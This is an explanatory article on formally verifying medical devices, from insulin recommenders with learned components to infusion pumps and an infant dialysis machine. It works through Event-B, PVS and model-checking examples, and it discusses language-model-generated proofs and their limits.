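# Formal verification of medical devices that contain learned components

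## Learned components in medical devices and what a formal proof covers

Some medical devices now run software with a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such a component might estimate the food on a plate from a photograph or propose a drug dose. Formal verification checks software by mathematical proof. An engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of what must hold, and then proves that the program (or a model of it) satisfies it in every case the model covers, whereas testing checks only a sample of cases.

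*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how aircraft makers already use formal proofs on flight software, under a certification standard that has allowed for them since the 2010s. Trained components are hard to verify this way, so researchers who work on medical devices often leave the trained part unproved and prove properties of the software around it. They have tried this approach on people in insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes.

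### From a sensor reading to a dose

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas stops producing insulin, the hormone that lets tissues absorb glucose from the blood, so the person has to take insulin. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of people with the condition at 8.4 million worldwide. The researchers also built an automated insulin delivery system, also called GlucOS, whose basic loop is typical.

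A continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor under the skin, reports glucose about every five minutes. The software combines each new reading with recent readings and doses. A learned model predicts future glucose levels and proposes an amount of insulin, which a pump delivers. In GlucOS, each command sets the pump's rate for 30 minutes, but the software recalculates the rate when the next reading arrives five minutes later.

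The learned model in this loop is a recommender, which proposes an action that other software or a person may accept, change or refuse. Learned components can also be used elsewhere in a system. *A Hybrid CNN–MLLM Architecture for Image-Based Nutrition Estimation* describes a design in which the trained part only estimates the carbohydrate in a meal, and a fixed formula turns that estimate into a dose.

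Much of the loop does not depend on how the recommender computes a dose. For example, the software should not dose on a stale reading or send the pump the same bolus twice. A task model precisely describes the steps, states and limits of a procedure, independent of how each recommendation is produced. Brown, Martin and colleagues argued in *Towards a Formal Model of Type 1 Diabetes for Artificial Intelligence* that a verified "core task model" of the person and the recommender should be a research priority. The small model they published leaves out the dose computation. It includes a suggested dose and rules for handling one that is negative or too large.

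A trained model makes a device harder to verify, but it may dose insulin better. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning*, compared a learned method with the standard dose calculator on ten simulated adults who miscounted their meals by up to 30%. With regular meals, time in range (the share of time glucose stays within the usual target of 70 to 180 mg/dL) was 90.1% under the learned method and 85.9% under the calculator. Ten simulated patients over a few days is thin evidence, but the calculator had the advantage of using each patient's exact settings, which nobody knows in real life.

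### How much insulin, and what happens when it is too much

People need insulin in two forms. Basal insulin is the continuous background supply, which holds glucose steady overnight and between meals. A bolus is a single dose, usually to cover a meal or bring down a high reading.

The ordinary bolus formula needs two personal settings. The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor is how far one unit lowers glucose, so it expresses the person's insulin sensitivity. The formula also subtracts insulin on board, which is insulin already delivered that has not yet acted:

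dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin on board

*Simulation-Based Evaluation of Treatment Adjustment to Exercise in Type 1 Diabetes* uses a ratio of 15 g per unit and a correction factor of 20 mg/dL per unit for one "typical" person. Suppose that person is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate and has a glucose of 180 mg/dL and a target of 140 mg/dL. They took 3 units two hours ago, and half of that dose is still active. The meal needs 60 ÷ 15 = 4 units, and the correction needs 40 ÷ 20 = 2 units. Subtracting the 1.5 units still active leaves a bolus of 4.5 units.

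That 1.5 is an estimate, though, because no sensor measures insulin on board. Software calculates it from the delivery history and an assumed rate of decay. *AIDCare* uses a decay time of three to four hours, while Venugopalan and colleagues say insulin can take up to six hours to absorb fully. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* describes a pump that lets the duration be set from two to six hours. The half in the example corresponds to straight-line decay over four hours. With identical readings and a correct calculation, the same person would get 5 units if the duration were set to three hours and 4 units if it were set to six.

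Now suppose the person takes the 4.5 units and then doesn't eat. Six units are active in total, enough to lower glucose by 120 mg/dL, from 180 to 60. This is below the 70 mg/dL threshold for hypoglycaemia in the American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024). Glucose below 54 mg/dL needs immediate action, and a severe episode, in which the person needs someone else's help to recover, can progress to seizure, coma or death.

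The remedy for an insulin overdose is fast-acting carbohydrate, usually 15 g with glucose checked again after 15 minutes, or the hormone glucagon for someone who can't eat. Both raise glucose, but nothing can remove the insulin, as Venugopalan and colleagues stress. A person can avoid the harm from most bad software advice by ignoring it, but can only counteract an overdose that a pump has already delivered. Most of the safety properties that engineers try to prove about insulin are therefore upper limits. Too little insulin also kills, but it takes days rather than hours.

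### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether the software meets its specification. A device can pass verification and still be dangerous, because the specification may not be the right one for patients. Checking the specification itself is called validation.

The model by Brown and colleagues restricts the maximum-bolus setting to 50.0 units or less, a range they took from a commercial glucose meter. Their proof that no suggested dose exceeds the maximum is sound. But the right dose in the example above was 4.5 units, so a device with its maximum set to 50 could deliver ten times that and still satisfy the proven property. In practice, somebody would set a lower maximum for each patient, but choosing that number is a clinical decision that a theorem prover cannot check.

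A useless device would satisfy some specifications. For example, a pump that never delivers anything respects every upper limit on dose. A decent specification must therefore also require the device to act, and the clinical goals behind it differ between patients. The American Diabetes Association recommends that most adults spend less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL, but it recommends less than 1% for older adults and accepts more time at high glucose in return.

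When a proof concerns a model of a device and not its code, validation must also show that the model faithfully represents the device. *Verification of User Interface Software* (Harrison, Masci and colleagues, 2016) lists this among the main challenges for developers. If the model leaves out a button, the proof doesn't cover what happens when a user presses it. Terminology varies across this literature. Brown and colleagues call a model "validated" once its proofs succeed, which is more commonly called verification.

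### The main kinds of proof

An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach, for example "the stored bolus is never above the maximum". In theorem proving, an engineer proves an invariant by showing that it holds at the start and that every event that can change the state preserves it. The invariant then holds after any number of events in any order. Automatic solvers can often prove the individual steps. For harder theorems, engineers can use interactive proof assistants, in which a person supplies the ideas, often slowly, and a small trusted core checks every step.

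Model checking replaces the argument with a search through every reachable state of a finite model for one that breaks the specification. It could try every order in which a user might press "confirm", "cancel" and "repeat", and find any that delivers one bolus twice. Model checkers can also handle requirements to act, such as "a confirmed bolus is eventually delivered or the user gets an alarm". The number of states grows very quickly as the model gets larger, so engineers simplify the model. Urban and Miné point out that the result then holds only for the simplified model.

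Hoare logic works on program code. The engineer writes a precondition, which must be true before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition, which must be true after it, and proves that the first guarantees the second. Here is a line that limits a suggested dose s to a maximum M and stores the result as d:

{M ≥ 0}  d := min(M, max(0, s))  {0 ≤ d ≤ M}

The precondition is necessary because a stored maximum of −1 would make d equal to −1. The proof places no condition on s, so it holds for any number, including one from a neural network that nobody understands. A good part of the work on learned medical software relies on this.

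A proof that treats the value s as an ordinary number doesn't cover the case where s is "not a number", a special value in computer arithmetic. Operations like zero divided by zero produce this value, and comparisons with it don't behave normally. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, cite a case in which an error of this kind caused uncontrolled acceleration. Urban and Miné ask that such idealisations in verification tools be stated openly.

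Reachability analysis starts from a range of inputs and computes every output that can result. In the correction part of the bolus formula, with a target of 140 and a factor of 20, any glucose between 160 and 200 gives a correction between 1 and 3 units. For a neural network, software computes these ranges layer by layer. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) explain in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* that many of these methods compute a range somewhat wider than the true one. An upper limit that holds for the wider range also holds for the true outputs. If the limit fails for the wider range, the cause may be a real fault or only the extra width of the computed range.

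### Why trained models are harder

In guidance for autonomous vehicles, Khlaaf and Ryan cite a 2003 NASA paper by Schumann and colleagues for the basic difficulty. Conventional verification is based on the idea that how engineers design and build software determines what it does. A trained model's design determines how it learns, but not what it will learn.

The bolus calculator's source code shows the division by the carbohydrate ratio. A neural network's source code is mostly matrix multiplication, and it would look much the same if the network classified photographs. How the network responds to a glucose reading depends on its weights, the numbers that training produced. An engineer could therefore prove the code correct without learning what doses the network would recommend.

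The specification is also a problem, and probably the deeper one. A proof needs a mathematical statement of the right output. The right insulin dose depends on how fast a meal will digest, how sensitive to insulin the person is that day and whether they are about to go for a run, and no complete formal definition of it exists. Khlaaf and Ryan observe that the proof techniques suit systems with a full mathematical specification, which engineers could build in ordinary code. If the right dose could be specified for every situation, engineers could program it directly instead of training a model.

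Partial specifications exist. Cai and colleagues warn that a learned glucose model can fit its data well and still contradict physiology. Because people take large insulin doses with large meals, a model could learn that more insulin goes with higher glucose. Cai and colleagues therefore require during training that predicted glucose fall as insulin rises and rise with carbohydrate. For their type of model, they derive inequalities on the coefficients that enforce both conditions.

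These conditions are sensible and rule out the most obvious errors, but they are weak. A model that predicts a fall of 1 mg/dL per unit, for a person whose glucose actually falls by 20, satisfies the insulin condition. Software that relied on this model would recommend 40 units for the 2-unit correction in the example. Cai and colleagues also cap the dose, limit how much it can change from the previous one, and account for insulin on board.

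### Three places to put a proof

An engineer can prove properties of the procedure around the model, of a check of the model's outputs while the device runs, or of the model itself. The differences become clear if the recommender in the example mistakenly proposes 45 units instead of 4.5.

A proof about the procedure treats the recommendation as an unknown number. It can establish that no dose reaches the pump without a fresh reading, or that none exceeds the patient's maximum. Retraining the recommender doesn't invalidate the proof, which doesn't depend on the weights. But if the maximum is 10 units, a fifth of what the model by Brown and colleagues permits, the software cuts a recommendation of 45 units to 10, which is still 5.5 too many. A simple calculation with the correction factor puts the person at 30 mg/dL, 110 below target. A fixed limit that allows enough insulin for a large dinner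 gives little protection against an overdose at a small one.

A runtime check can do better because it can use the current state. Software computes a limit from, for example, current glucose and insulin on board, and replaces any proposal that breaks it. This approach is called runtime assurance. The engineer has to prove that the check is correct but does not have to verify the recommender. In GlucOS, the check is part of the trusted computing base, the code that must be correct for the safety claim to hold, and the learned model is outside it.

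The claim still depends on assumptions that nobody proved. Venugopalan and colleagues assume that the operating system, glucose sensor and pump hardware work correctly and are free from attack. If the sensor reads far too high, a correct check could still allow an overdose. A limit that is too tight also blocks the good proposals that were the reason for using a learned model.

A proof about the model itself would show, before anyone wore the device, whether the model could propose 45 units for inputs like these. Such a proof usually holds for one fixed set of weights, so each retraining requires a new one. It covers what the network computes, which may not match what the patient's body does.

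Newcomb and Ochoa searched the literature from 2020 to mid-2025 and found 46 studies that apply formal methods directly to machine learning. Some of their eight categories, such as reachability analysis, cover proofs about the model itself. Others, such as runtime verification and "shields" that block unsafe actions, cover ways to check or limit what the model does in operation. They left out studies of autonomous systems in general, so their count mostly excludes proofs about the surrounding procedure. The gaps they report include methods that don't scale to large models and very little real-world validation.

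## Proofs about infusion pumps and dialysis machines that contain no learning

A verified model of a procedure is useful even for devices with no learned components. Ordinary infusion pumps follow fixed rules to deliver a drug at a programmed rate, but they are still involved in many accidents. Harrison and colleagues cite an estimate of 56,000 adverse event reports involving them in the United States between 2005 and 2009, including at least 500 deaths. An adverse event report doesn't establish that the pump was at fault, and use error, such as a nurse entering the wrong rate, was a significant factor. Nurses often program these pumps under pressure, from paper prescriptions that vary in layout and units.

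A group of researchers, mostly in Britain and Portugal, therefore tried to prove properties of the buttons and screens.

### From FDA requirements to a reference model

A patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump gives pain relief on demand. The patient has one button, which requests a preset bolus. A clinician programs everything else, within hard limits that a technician usually sets. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drafted 97 generic safety requirements for these pumps, and almost half of them concern the user interface.

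The FDA also promoted "usage models", which *Developing and Verifying User Interface Requirements for Infusion Pumps* (Rukšėnas, Masci and Curzon, 2015) describes as formal representations of how a broad class of devices behaves. Once a usage model had been checked against the safety requirements, a manufacturer would only have to show that its product complied with the model. This was appealing because a typical submission at the time ran to tens of thousands of pages, and FDA reviewers worked from the documents without evaluating the device itself.

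In *Verification of interactive software for medical devices*, Masci, Curzon and colleagues (2013) used two models to study an existing commercial PCA pump. The reference model contains the FDA's requirements and nothing about any particular pump. The concrete model describes the commercial pump's buttons, screens and timers.

Refinement connects the reference model to the concrete model of the pump. It generally means replacing an abstract model with a more detailed one while proving that the earlier properties still hold. Here, the researchers defined what each general term in the reference model means on this pump. The theorem prover PVS then turned each requirement into a statement about the concrete model, which the researchers had to prove.

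### One requirement, from English to proof

The FDA's requirement 2.2.3 reads, "Clearing of the pump settings and resetting of the pump shall require confirmation." It is meant to keep a clinician or patient from wiping the settings by accident.

Even this sentence is ambiguous. The "and" could mean that the rule applies only when someone does both things, or when they do either, or when they do one after the other. Masci and colleagues asked the FDA, which confirmed that it meant either. In logic, with ∨ for "or" and ⇒ for "implies", the requirement becomes:

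(clearing settings ∨ resetting pump) ⇒ require confirmation

They then had to define the three terms for the real pump:

- Clearing settings means pressing the "clear" button while entering a number, or from the main menu when no infusion is running.
- Resetting the pump means pressing "clear" from that same menu, or holding down the "on" button for more than three seconds, which switches the pump off and returns its settings to their defaults.
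- Requiring confirmation means that the pump's next state is one of its confirmation screens.

The proof is by induction, as for any invariant. PVS proved automatically, in seconds, that the property holds when the pump starts. Its first attempt to prove that every button press preserves the property failed because the attempt included impossible states, such as a pump that is infusing while switched off. The researchers added a few conditions on when each button can act, and PVS finished the proof.

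The theorem establishes only that a confirmation screen appears, not that the pump keeps its old settings if the user backs out. Turning the pump off by holding down the "on" button also counts as confirmed, because the pump displays a power-off message during the three-second countdown, even though the user only keeps pressing the same button. A regulator might not accept this interpretation. Masci and colleagues expect manufacturers and regulators to negotiate such interpretations during review, and both can at least read them in the formal version.

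Harrison and colleagues later wrote a stronger version for a different pump, the Alaris GP, which hospitals use for infusions into a vein. Suppose the volume to be infused is x. Their property requires the volume to stay x when the user asks to clear it, then become 0 if the user confirms or stay x if the user does anything else. PVS proved this automatically.

Rukšėnas and colleagues built a similar version in stages in Event-B, a modelling language in which the state changes only through named events. Each event can have guards, conditions that must be true before it may occur. Their first model includes only the rule that an attempt to clear the settings triggers a request for confirmation. A refinement adds the user's acknowledgement, and a second splits the acknowledgement into "confirm", which blanks the settings, and "quit", which leaves them unchanged. They proved at each stage that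 the new model correctly refines the previous one.

### A requirement that failed

To prevent accidental tampering, the FDA also requires "at least two steps" to change a setting such as the flow rate or the volume to be infused. PVS proved that the Alaris pump meets this requirement for the volume and the time, but the proof failed for the infusion rate.

The counter-example showed that the pump satisfies the rule for the rate only if clinicians always lock the rate before starting the infusion. The pump displays a reminder to lock it, but no theorem about the pump can show that clinicians act on the reminder. Harrison and colleagues therefore concluded that someone would have to check whether clinicians in the hospital concerned always do so.

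The two-step rule is also unclear about what happens between the steps. Suppose a nurse changes the volume from 50 ml to 500 ml and the pump switches off before she confirms. If the pump keeps unconfirmed values in a temporary store, the setting is still 50 ml. If it applies changes immediately and restores the old value only when the user cancels, the setting is now 500 ml. Rukšėnas and colleagues formalised both designs, which differ only when something interrupts the entry, and found that both satisfy the two-step requirement. They left it to regulators to decide whether both are acceptable. They also proved that volume entry on the Alaris, as they modelled it, uses a temporary store.

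The Event-B work also makes proofs reusable. The researchers had already proved the data-entry requirements for a whole class of interfaces that use four arrow keys, two slow and two fast. To cover the Alaris, they only needed to show that its volume entry belongs to that class. The FDA clears many devices in the same way, by accepting evidence that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The researchers did not resolve how to show that separate proofs of separate requirements are consistent.

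### What a proof can include about the user

A proof about a user interface covers key presses in any order, including clumsy and mistaken sequences, not just the ones in the manual. Harrison and colleagues used such proofs to look for designs that make errors more likely.

One property to be proved in PVS was that pressing "up" and then "down" returns the infusion rate to its original value. The proof failed at 99.9. The keys change the rate in steps of 0.1 below 100 and in steps of 1 from 100 upwards, so pressing "up" at 99.9 gives 100, and pressing "down" then gives 99. A nurse who pressed "up" once too often and then "down" to correct it would not get back to the original rate. The manufacturer corrected the keys' behaviour at such boundaries in later versions of the software.

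Another property required the top line of the display to change whenever the data-entry mode changes. It failed because two modes both show "volume to be infused", although the arrow keys scroll through a menu of standard bag sizes in one and adjust the number in the other. Harrison and colleagues excluded this case from the theorem, suggesting that the rest of the screen looks different enough to prevent confusion. They may well be right, but the proof provides no evidence for this judgement about human attention, though a trial with nurses could.

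The Event-B models of data entry include an easily missed assumption that the user eventually stops changing the number and confirms or cancels. Rukšėnas and colleagues marked this as an assumption and didn't try to prove it.

### Checking that the model matches the device

The researchers had to reconstruct their models of the pumps. Harrison and colleagues didn't have the Alaris pump's source code, so they worked from user manuals, simulations and the pump itself. Masci and colleagues acknowledge that a model built this way may contain mistakes.

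A mismatch between the model and the real pump can make a proof worthless. If the model included a confirmation screen that the real pump doesn't show in some mode, PVS would prove the confirmation requirement even though a single press could still wipe the pump's settings in that mode.

Engineers can check a model of a pump against the real device by giving a model checker a claim that should be false, such as "if the volume is set to 7, the pump never delivers 7". The model checker searches for a counter-example and returns a complete sequence of steps in which the pump does deliver 7. The engineers compare this sequence with logs from the actual device. If the model checker finds no counter-example, the model is wrong, because a working pump delivers the volume it is set to.

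Engineers can also run the model, a technique they often call animation. Harrison and colleagues generated an on-screen prototype from their PVS model that looked like the pump, and explored it with expert users and the pump's manual. They report that they couldn't distinguish its behaviour from the real pump's except in the precise timings. Clinicians and regulators who can't read logic can still press the buttons on a prototype and point out behaviour that seems wrong.

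A simulation, like any test, covers only the paths somebody chooses to try. Harrison and colleagues also had to simplify their first model, which allowed only whole numbers from 0 to 7 for rates, volumes and times. They translated it by hand into a fuller PVS model with realistic number entry, but didn't formally prove that the two models agree.

Masci and colleagues recommend replaying sequences on the real pump after successful proofs as well as after failed ones. Engineers tend to investigate a failure anyway, but they have little reason to look for a mistake in the model when a proof succeeds.

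### The infant dialysis machine

Haemodialysis does the work of failing kidneys by drawing blood from the body, filtering it and returning it. This is very difficult in small babies because they have so little blood. A hospital in Newcastle upon Tyne built a machine called NIDUS for babies under 8 kg, with a circuit that holds about 10 ml of blood. The hospital had used it experimentally for five years and needed regulatory approval before others could use it.

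Harrison, Freitas and colleagues analysed the controller software, about 4,500 lines of C and C++, in *Formal Techniques in the Safety Analysis of Software Components* (2019). Its logic comes from a spreadsheet with 93 states and 30 events. For each state, the spreadsheet specifies what the motors, valves and alarms do and which state each event leads to.

The researchers automatically translated a spreadsheet into a form that a model checker could search. The developers had used the same spreadsheet to create the controller's data, which made the dialysis model easier to trust than the pump models. The researchers simplified the queue in which events wait, so the results don't cover lost or corrupted events. The analysis also didn't prove that the code driving the motors and valves follows the spreadsheet.

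The developers already had a risk log, which listed hazards and the measures that control them. One measure against the hazard of blood loss was to let the valve to the baby open only while the machine is in dialysis mode. The researchers wrote this as a logical property, and the log then referred to the result. A reviewer could trace the hazard to the control measure, the software requirement and the evidence, which is the kind of traceability that the software standard BS EN 62304 requires. Of the 252 requirements in the log, 47 were risk-control measures that relied at least partly on the model, through 23 properties.

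Several properties failed at first. One requirement in the log was that, during dialysis, one syringe must move backwards whenever the other moves forwards. The model checker found a sequence of five events, including a power interruption and a stalled motor, that violated the formula for this requirement. The machine wasn't dialysing at that point, but the formula omitted the requirement's opening condition, "During DIALYSIS". Once the researchers restored it, the property held.

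The requirement about errors needed more repair. It stated that after any error event, in any state, the machine must go to an error state. This was false when the alarm was inhibited, in reset mode, and in a "warm start" state. The researchers had also wrongly listed one state as an error state. They judged each exception acceptable and recorded their reasons in the safety documentation. This is legitimate, but the final theorem covers noticeably less than the original requirement. Any property can be made true with enough exceptions, so a reviewer should probably spend more time on them than on the proof.

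The clinician must close a clip before changing the syringe of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, and reopen it afterwards. The controller can't detect whether the clip is open. The researchers therefore proved that, during dialysis, the latest displayed instruction about the clip was to open it. They assumed that the clinician would remember this instruction.

### What the source code analysis found

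The spreadsheet model can't reveal programming mistakes, so the researchers analysed the code separately. They added preconditions and postconditions to the functions, in the style of Hoare logic, and the commercial tool eCv++ generated 782 statements to prove. It proved 721 automatically. Its own prover couldn't settle 38 of the others, which mostly involved operations on individual bits or decimal arithmetic. The researchers used Isabelle, an interactive proof assistant, only for the remaining statements that the designers considered crucial, so they didn't prove the code completely.

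The analysis found about 50 coding issues. Many were minor, such as poor variable names, but eight were potential bugs. Two of those could have serious consequences if someone later compiled the software for a different processor, because processors and compilers can treat negative numbers differently in bit operations. For one function, the researchers ran the original and corrected versions on every possible input and listed where the results differed. The risk team used tests and simulations to judge the existing product safe, and flagged the problem for future versions.

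The results went into the documentation for a regulatory submission as supporting evidence, alongside ordinary test data. The machine's core safety comes from its hardware, which independently protects against critical errors such as air bubbles and clots. The researchers found no major flaws. Neither this study nor the pump studies measured whether the analysis made any difference to patients.

### The cost of proof and proofs written by language models

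Computing time was rarely the obstacle. Checking all the dialysis properties took 1.7 seconds on a laptop. Checking the Alaris model took around 90 minutes, counting only the properties the model checker could handle. Building the first dialysis model by hand took about seven hours, and the researchers could make most later changes during meetings with the developers.

The dialysis developers had no experience of formal methods, and the project brought in a specialist for a short time. Harrison and colleagues considered it unrealistic to refine the whole device from an initial Event-B model, partly because the machine already existed and partly because small teams lack the resources. Proofs about complete programs have taken far more work. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Proving that its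 code does exactly what its specification requires took years of expert work.

Language models may be increasing how much software can be formally verified. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem report that Claude, Anthropic's language model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). That is too much for anyone to read, but nobody has to, because a separate proof checker, Rocq, verified the proofs, according to the Russian-language news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") from РБК-Украина.

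The proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) cover a narrow set of properties. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, when it starts from one of 239 entry points with an input under 64 MB. The guarantee also depends on a model of the processor and operating system. The work still exposed real bugs, including one in an image decoder that takes about 64 MB of input to trigger and that ordinary tests would be unlikely to hit.

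Claude derived the specifications for these libraries from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. It didn't have to work out what the libraries are for, because "doesn't crash" means much the same for an image decoder as for a file compressor. A pump could satisfy a property like that and still let one press change the infusion rate. Proofs that take little effort would help with work like proving the statements that eCv++ left unproved in the dialysis code, but they would do little for the confirmation requirement, where PVS needed only seconds and the hard part was deciding what the sentence meant.

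Tolmach and Klaus argue more generally that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. They work for a company that sells verification, and they wrote three weeks before Anthropic published its results, in response to an earlier example of Claude formalising software. Much of their evidence comes from other people's research. In one benchmark, leading language models wrote formal models of real systems that scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the actual code.

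Researchers asked a language model to formalise the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45. In its formal version, the model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition is never met, and a proof checker would accept a proof of the false statement. The same could happen with a pump property whose condition describes a state that the pump never reaches.

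An experiment by Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much a good specification helps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 source code containing 21 known bugs and had it look for them by writing informal correctness proofs, which no proof checker verified. The model found 8 bugs when it had to infer from the code which invariant should hold, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the invariant. The sample is small and comes from only four software projects, but the model and the code were the same both times.

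A correct specification and a checked proof don't rule out bugs in the software underneath. *Who watches the watchers*, on kirancodes.me, reports that fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib, a widely used compression library, exposed a memory bug in the runtime of Lean, the proof language. The runtime is part of the trusted computing base, and the proof didn't cover it.

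## The PEPPER insulin recommender and its formal task model

The pumps and the dialysis machine follow fixed rules, whereas an insulin recommender that learns may change its advice over time. Brown and colleagues at Oxford Brookes University proposed their verified core task model with such recommenders in mind. Their paper is undated, but its newest references are from 2016, so it probably appeared that year or soon after. Their funding came from PEPPER (Patient Empowerment through Predictive Personalised Decision Support), a European Union project that built a bolus recommender and tested it on patients.

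They noted that many people resist letting AI make dosing decisions for fear of losing control. They hoped that proofs would build trust, and that a precise model would help clinicians and computer scientists agree on what the software must do. They didn't expect to prove the learned part correct as a whole, and suggested instead building it from components proved correct or running it inside a formally verified, deterministic safety system.

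The model comes from Brown's doctoral thesis, *Temporal case-based reasoning for insulin decision support* (2015). Before writing it, Brown examined a blood glucose meter with a built-in dose calculator and four phone apps. For one set of inputs, two of the apps recommended 5.0 units. A third, Diabetic Dosage, recommended 6.5, but the formula on its website gave 0.0. Another app accepted any number as a personal setting. Brown therefore began with limits on what the software may store, and copied them from the meter, the Accu-Chek Aviva Expert, because the FDA had approved it.

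### How Event-B works

Brown wrote the model in Event-B, the language that Rukšėnas and colleagues used for infusion pumps. Jean-Raymond Abrial developed Event-B from the older B-Method. An Event-B model has contexts, which define constants, and machines, which describe everything that can change. A machine contains variables (such as the maximum bolus), invariants on those variables, and events with guards, which are conditions that must be true for the event to happen. An event can take values from outside the machine as parameters, and its actions assign new values to variables. If the guards of several events are true, any one of those events may happen next.

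A software tool called Rodin reads the model and generates proof obligations, the statements that someone has to prove. As in any proof of an invariant, they cover the starting values and every event. For each event, the main obligation has this form:

invariants before the event ∧ guards ⇒ invariants after the event

An obligation that won't go through often points to a missing guard or an action that assigns the wrong value.

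A refined machine inherits the invariants of the machine it refines, and its events may do only what the original events allowed. An engineer can therefore prove a dose limit first and add the dose computation later without invalidating the proof.

### Three suggestions, worked through

In the published extract, the maximum bolus is a whole number from 0 to 500. Event-B has only whole numbers, so Brown multiplied quantities by ten to get one decimal place, and 500 means 50.0 units. The upper end of the target glucose range is between 5.5 and 15.0 mmol/L (99 to 270 mg/dL). The lower end is between 3.0 and 8.0 mmol/L and can't exceed the upper end.

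Only the comments in the model record the factor of ten, and provers don't check comments. Two comments in the paper are wrong because they describe the upper end of the target range but appear beside invariants about something else. These errors are harmless here, but a programmer who missed the factor of ten would set the maximum at 500 units. The thesis gives the maximum a starting value of 10, which means 1.0 unit. The meter has no default for this setting, and the proofs would also succeed if Brown had meant 10 units.

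The dose suggestion enters the model as a parameter, s, that could come from anywhere. Three events handle it. If s is between zero and the maximum, "bolusCalc" stores it unchanged. If s is negative, "bolusCalcNeg" stores zero, and if s is above the maximum, "bolusCalcMax" stores the maximum. With the maximum set to 50 units, suggestions of −2.0, 6.5 and 80 units go through as follows:

| Suggestion | Value of s | Event that can occur | Stored dose |
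|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 units | −20 | bolusCalcNeg | 0 |
| 6.5 units | 65 | bolusCalc | 65 (6.5 units) |
| 80 units | 800 | bolusCalcMax | 500 (50.0 units) |

The invariant requires the stored dose to be a natural number no larger than the maximum. The guards of bolusCalc impose this condition on s. bolusCalcNeg stores zero, which is a natural number and can't exceed the maximum because the maximum is at least zero. bolusCalcMax stores the maximum, so the dose can't exceed it. These proofs are simple, and the provers completed them automatically.

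The obligations become more useful when someone changes the model. If an engineer deleted the guard "s ≤ maximum" from bolusCalc, the proof would fail because s could be 800. An event that changes the settings must also preserve the invariant. If the stored dose is 6.5 units and the user lowers the maximum to 5, the event must also clear or reduce the stored dose, which a programmer could easily overlook.

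These obligations don't require every suggestion to have an event that handles it. Brown and colleagues added bolusCalcNeg and bolusCalcMax because the application needed them. Without them, the invariants would still hold, but the model would have no response to a suggestion of 80 units. The thesis seems to contain a small gap of this kind. In the refined model as printed, bolusCalc requires s to be greater than zero and bolusCalcNeg requires it to be less than zero, so no event handles a result of exactly zero. Event-B users can write an extra proof obligation to catch such gaps.

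### A limit for the device and a dose for a person

Every output in the table is within the proven limit, but a dose of 50 units could kill many of the people who might use the device. In the later PEPPER trial, the median participant took 32.6 units of bolus insulin a day. For roughly three quarters of the participants, a single bolus of 50 units was about as much as their daily total, or more.

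The meter's manufacturer presumably allows such a high maximum for the most insulin-resistant customers. Even when a clinician sets a lower maximum, the proof shows only that the recommended dose stays within it, not that the dose is safe. With a maximum of 10 units, for example, the phone apps' conflicting answers of 0.0, 5.0 and 6.5 units would all satisfy the invariant.

Reducing 80 units to 50 is also a questionable design. A suggestion of 80 units for someone who normally takes 5 almost certainly comes from an error, perhaps a mistyped carbohydrate entry, so the software has little reason to recommend the maximum allowed dose. RapidCalc, one of the apps Brown examined, highlights a dose in red when it exceeds the user's maximum. An event that stored zero and raised an alarm would satisfy the same invariant as bolusCalcMax, so the proof doesn't show which design is better.

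Storing a negative suggestion as zero also loses information. If one unit lowers glucose by 20 mg/dL, a suggestion of −2.0 units means the person is heading for about 40 mg/dL below target. Storing zero is right, but the person may also need to eat, and the model has no event for that.

### Adding the formula and the case base

Brown refined the model twice. The first refinement replaces the arbitrary suggestion with the result of the ordinary bolus formula. It adds variables for the planned carbohydrate (at most 240 g), the current glucose reading (at most 55.4 mmol/L) and the active insulin. A true-or-false variable prevents any calculation until the user has entered the carbohydrate and the glucose reading. Brown left out one of the meter's adjustments, an allowance for the rise in glucose after a meal, because the manual didn't explain it in enough detail. The refined model therefore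 specifies a calculator that is similar to the approved meter but not identical to it.

The second refinement adds a case base, a store of past meals. Each case has a number, which the model links to the carbohydrate, glucose reading, dose and time. One event adds a case after the software has produced a dose. Another works through recent cases and adds up the insulin still active, assuming that it declines linearly. Brown applied the maximum-bolus limit to new suggestions but not to stored doses, because a user might lower the maximum after taking a larger dose.

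The case base in this model is only a history of doses. The formula still determines the dose, and none of the events Brown describes involves finding a similar past meal and learning from it. Brown and colleagues wrote that the same technique "could be applied" to a calculator that includes AI, leaving that step for future work.

Brown reports that the provers discharged every proof obligation. This improved on earlier work at Oxford Brookes by Christine Poerschke, whose B-Method specification of an insulin adviser left some obligations unproved. But the thesis shows that an error can get past a complete set of proofs. The software should not suggest a dose until it has counted all the insulin still active. The guard that enforces this should compare the time since each past dose with the duration of insulin action, but as printed it compares the case's number with that duration.

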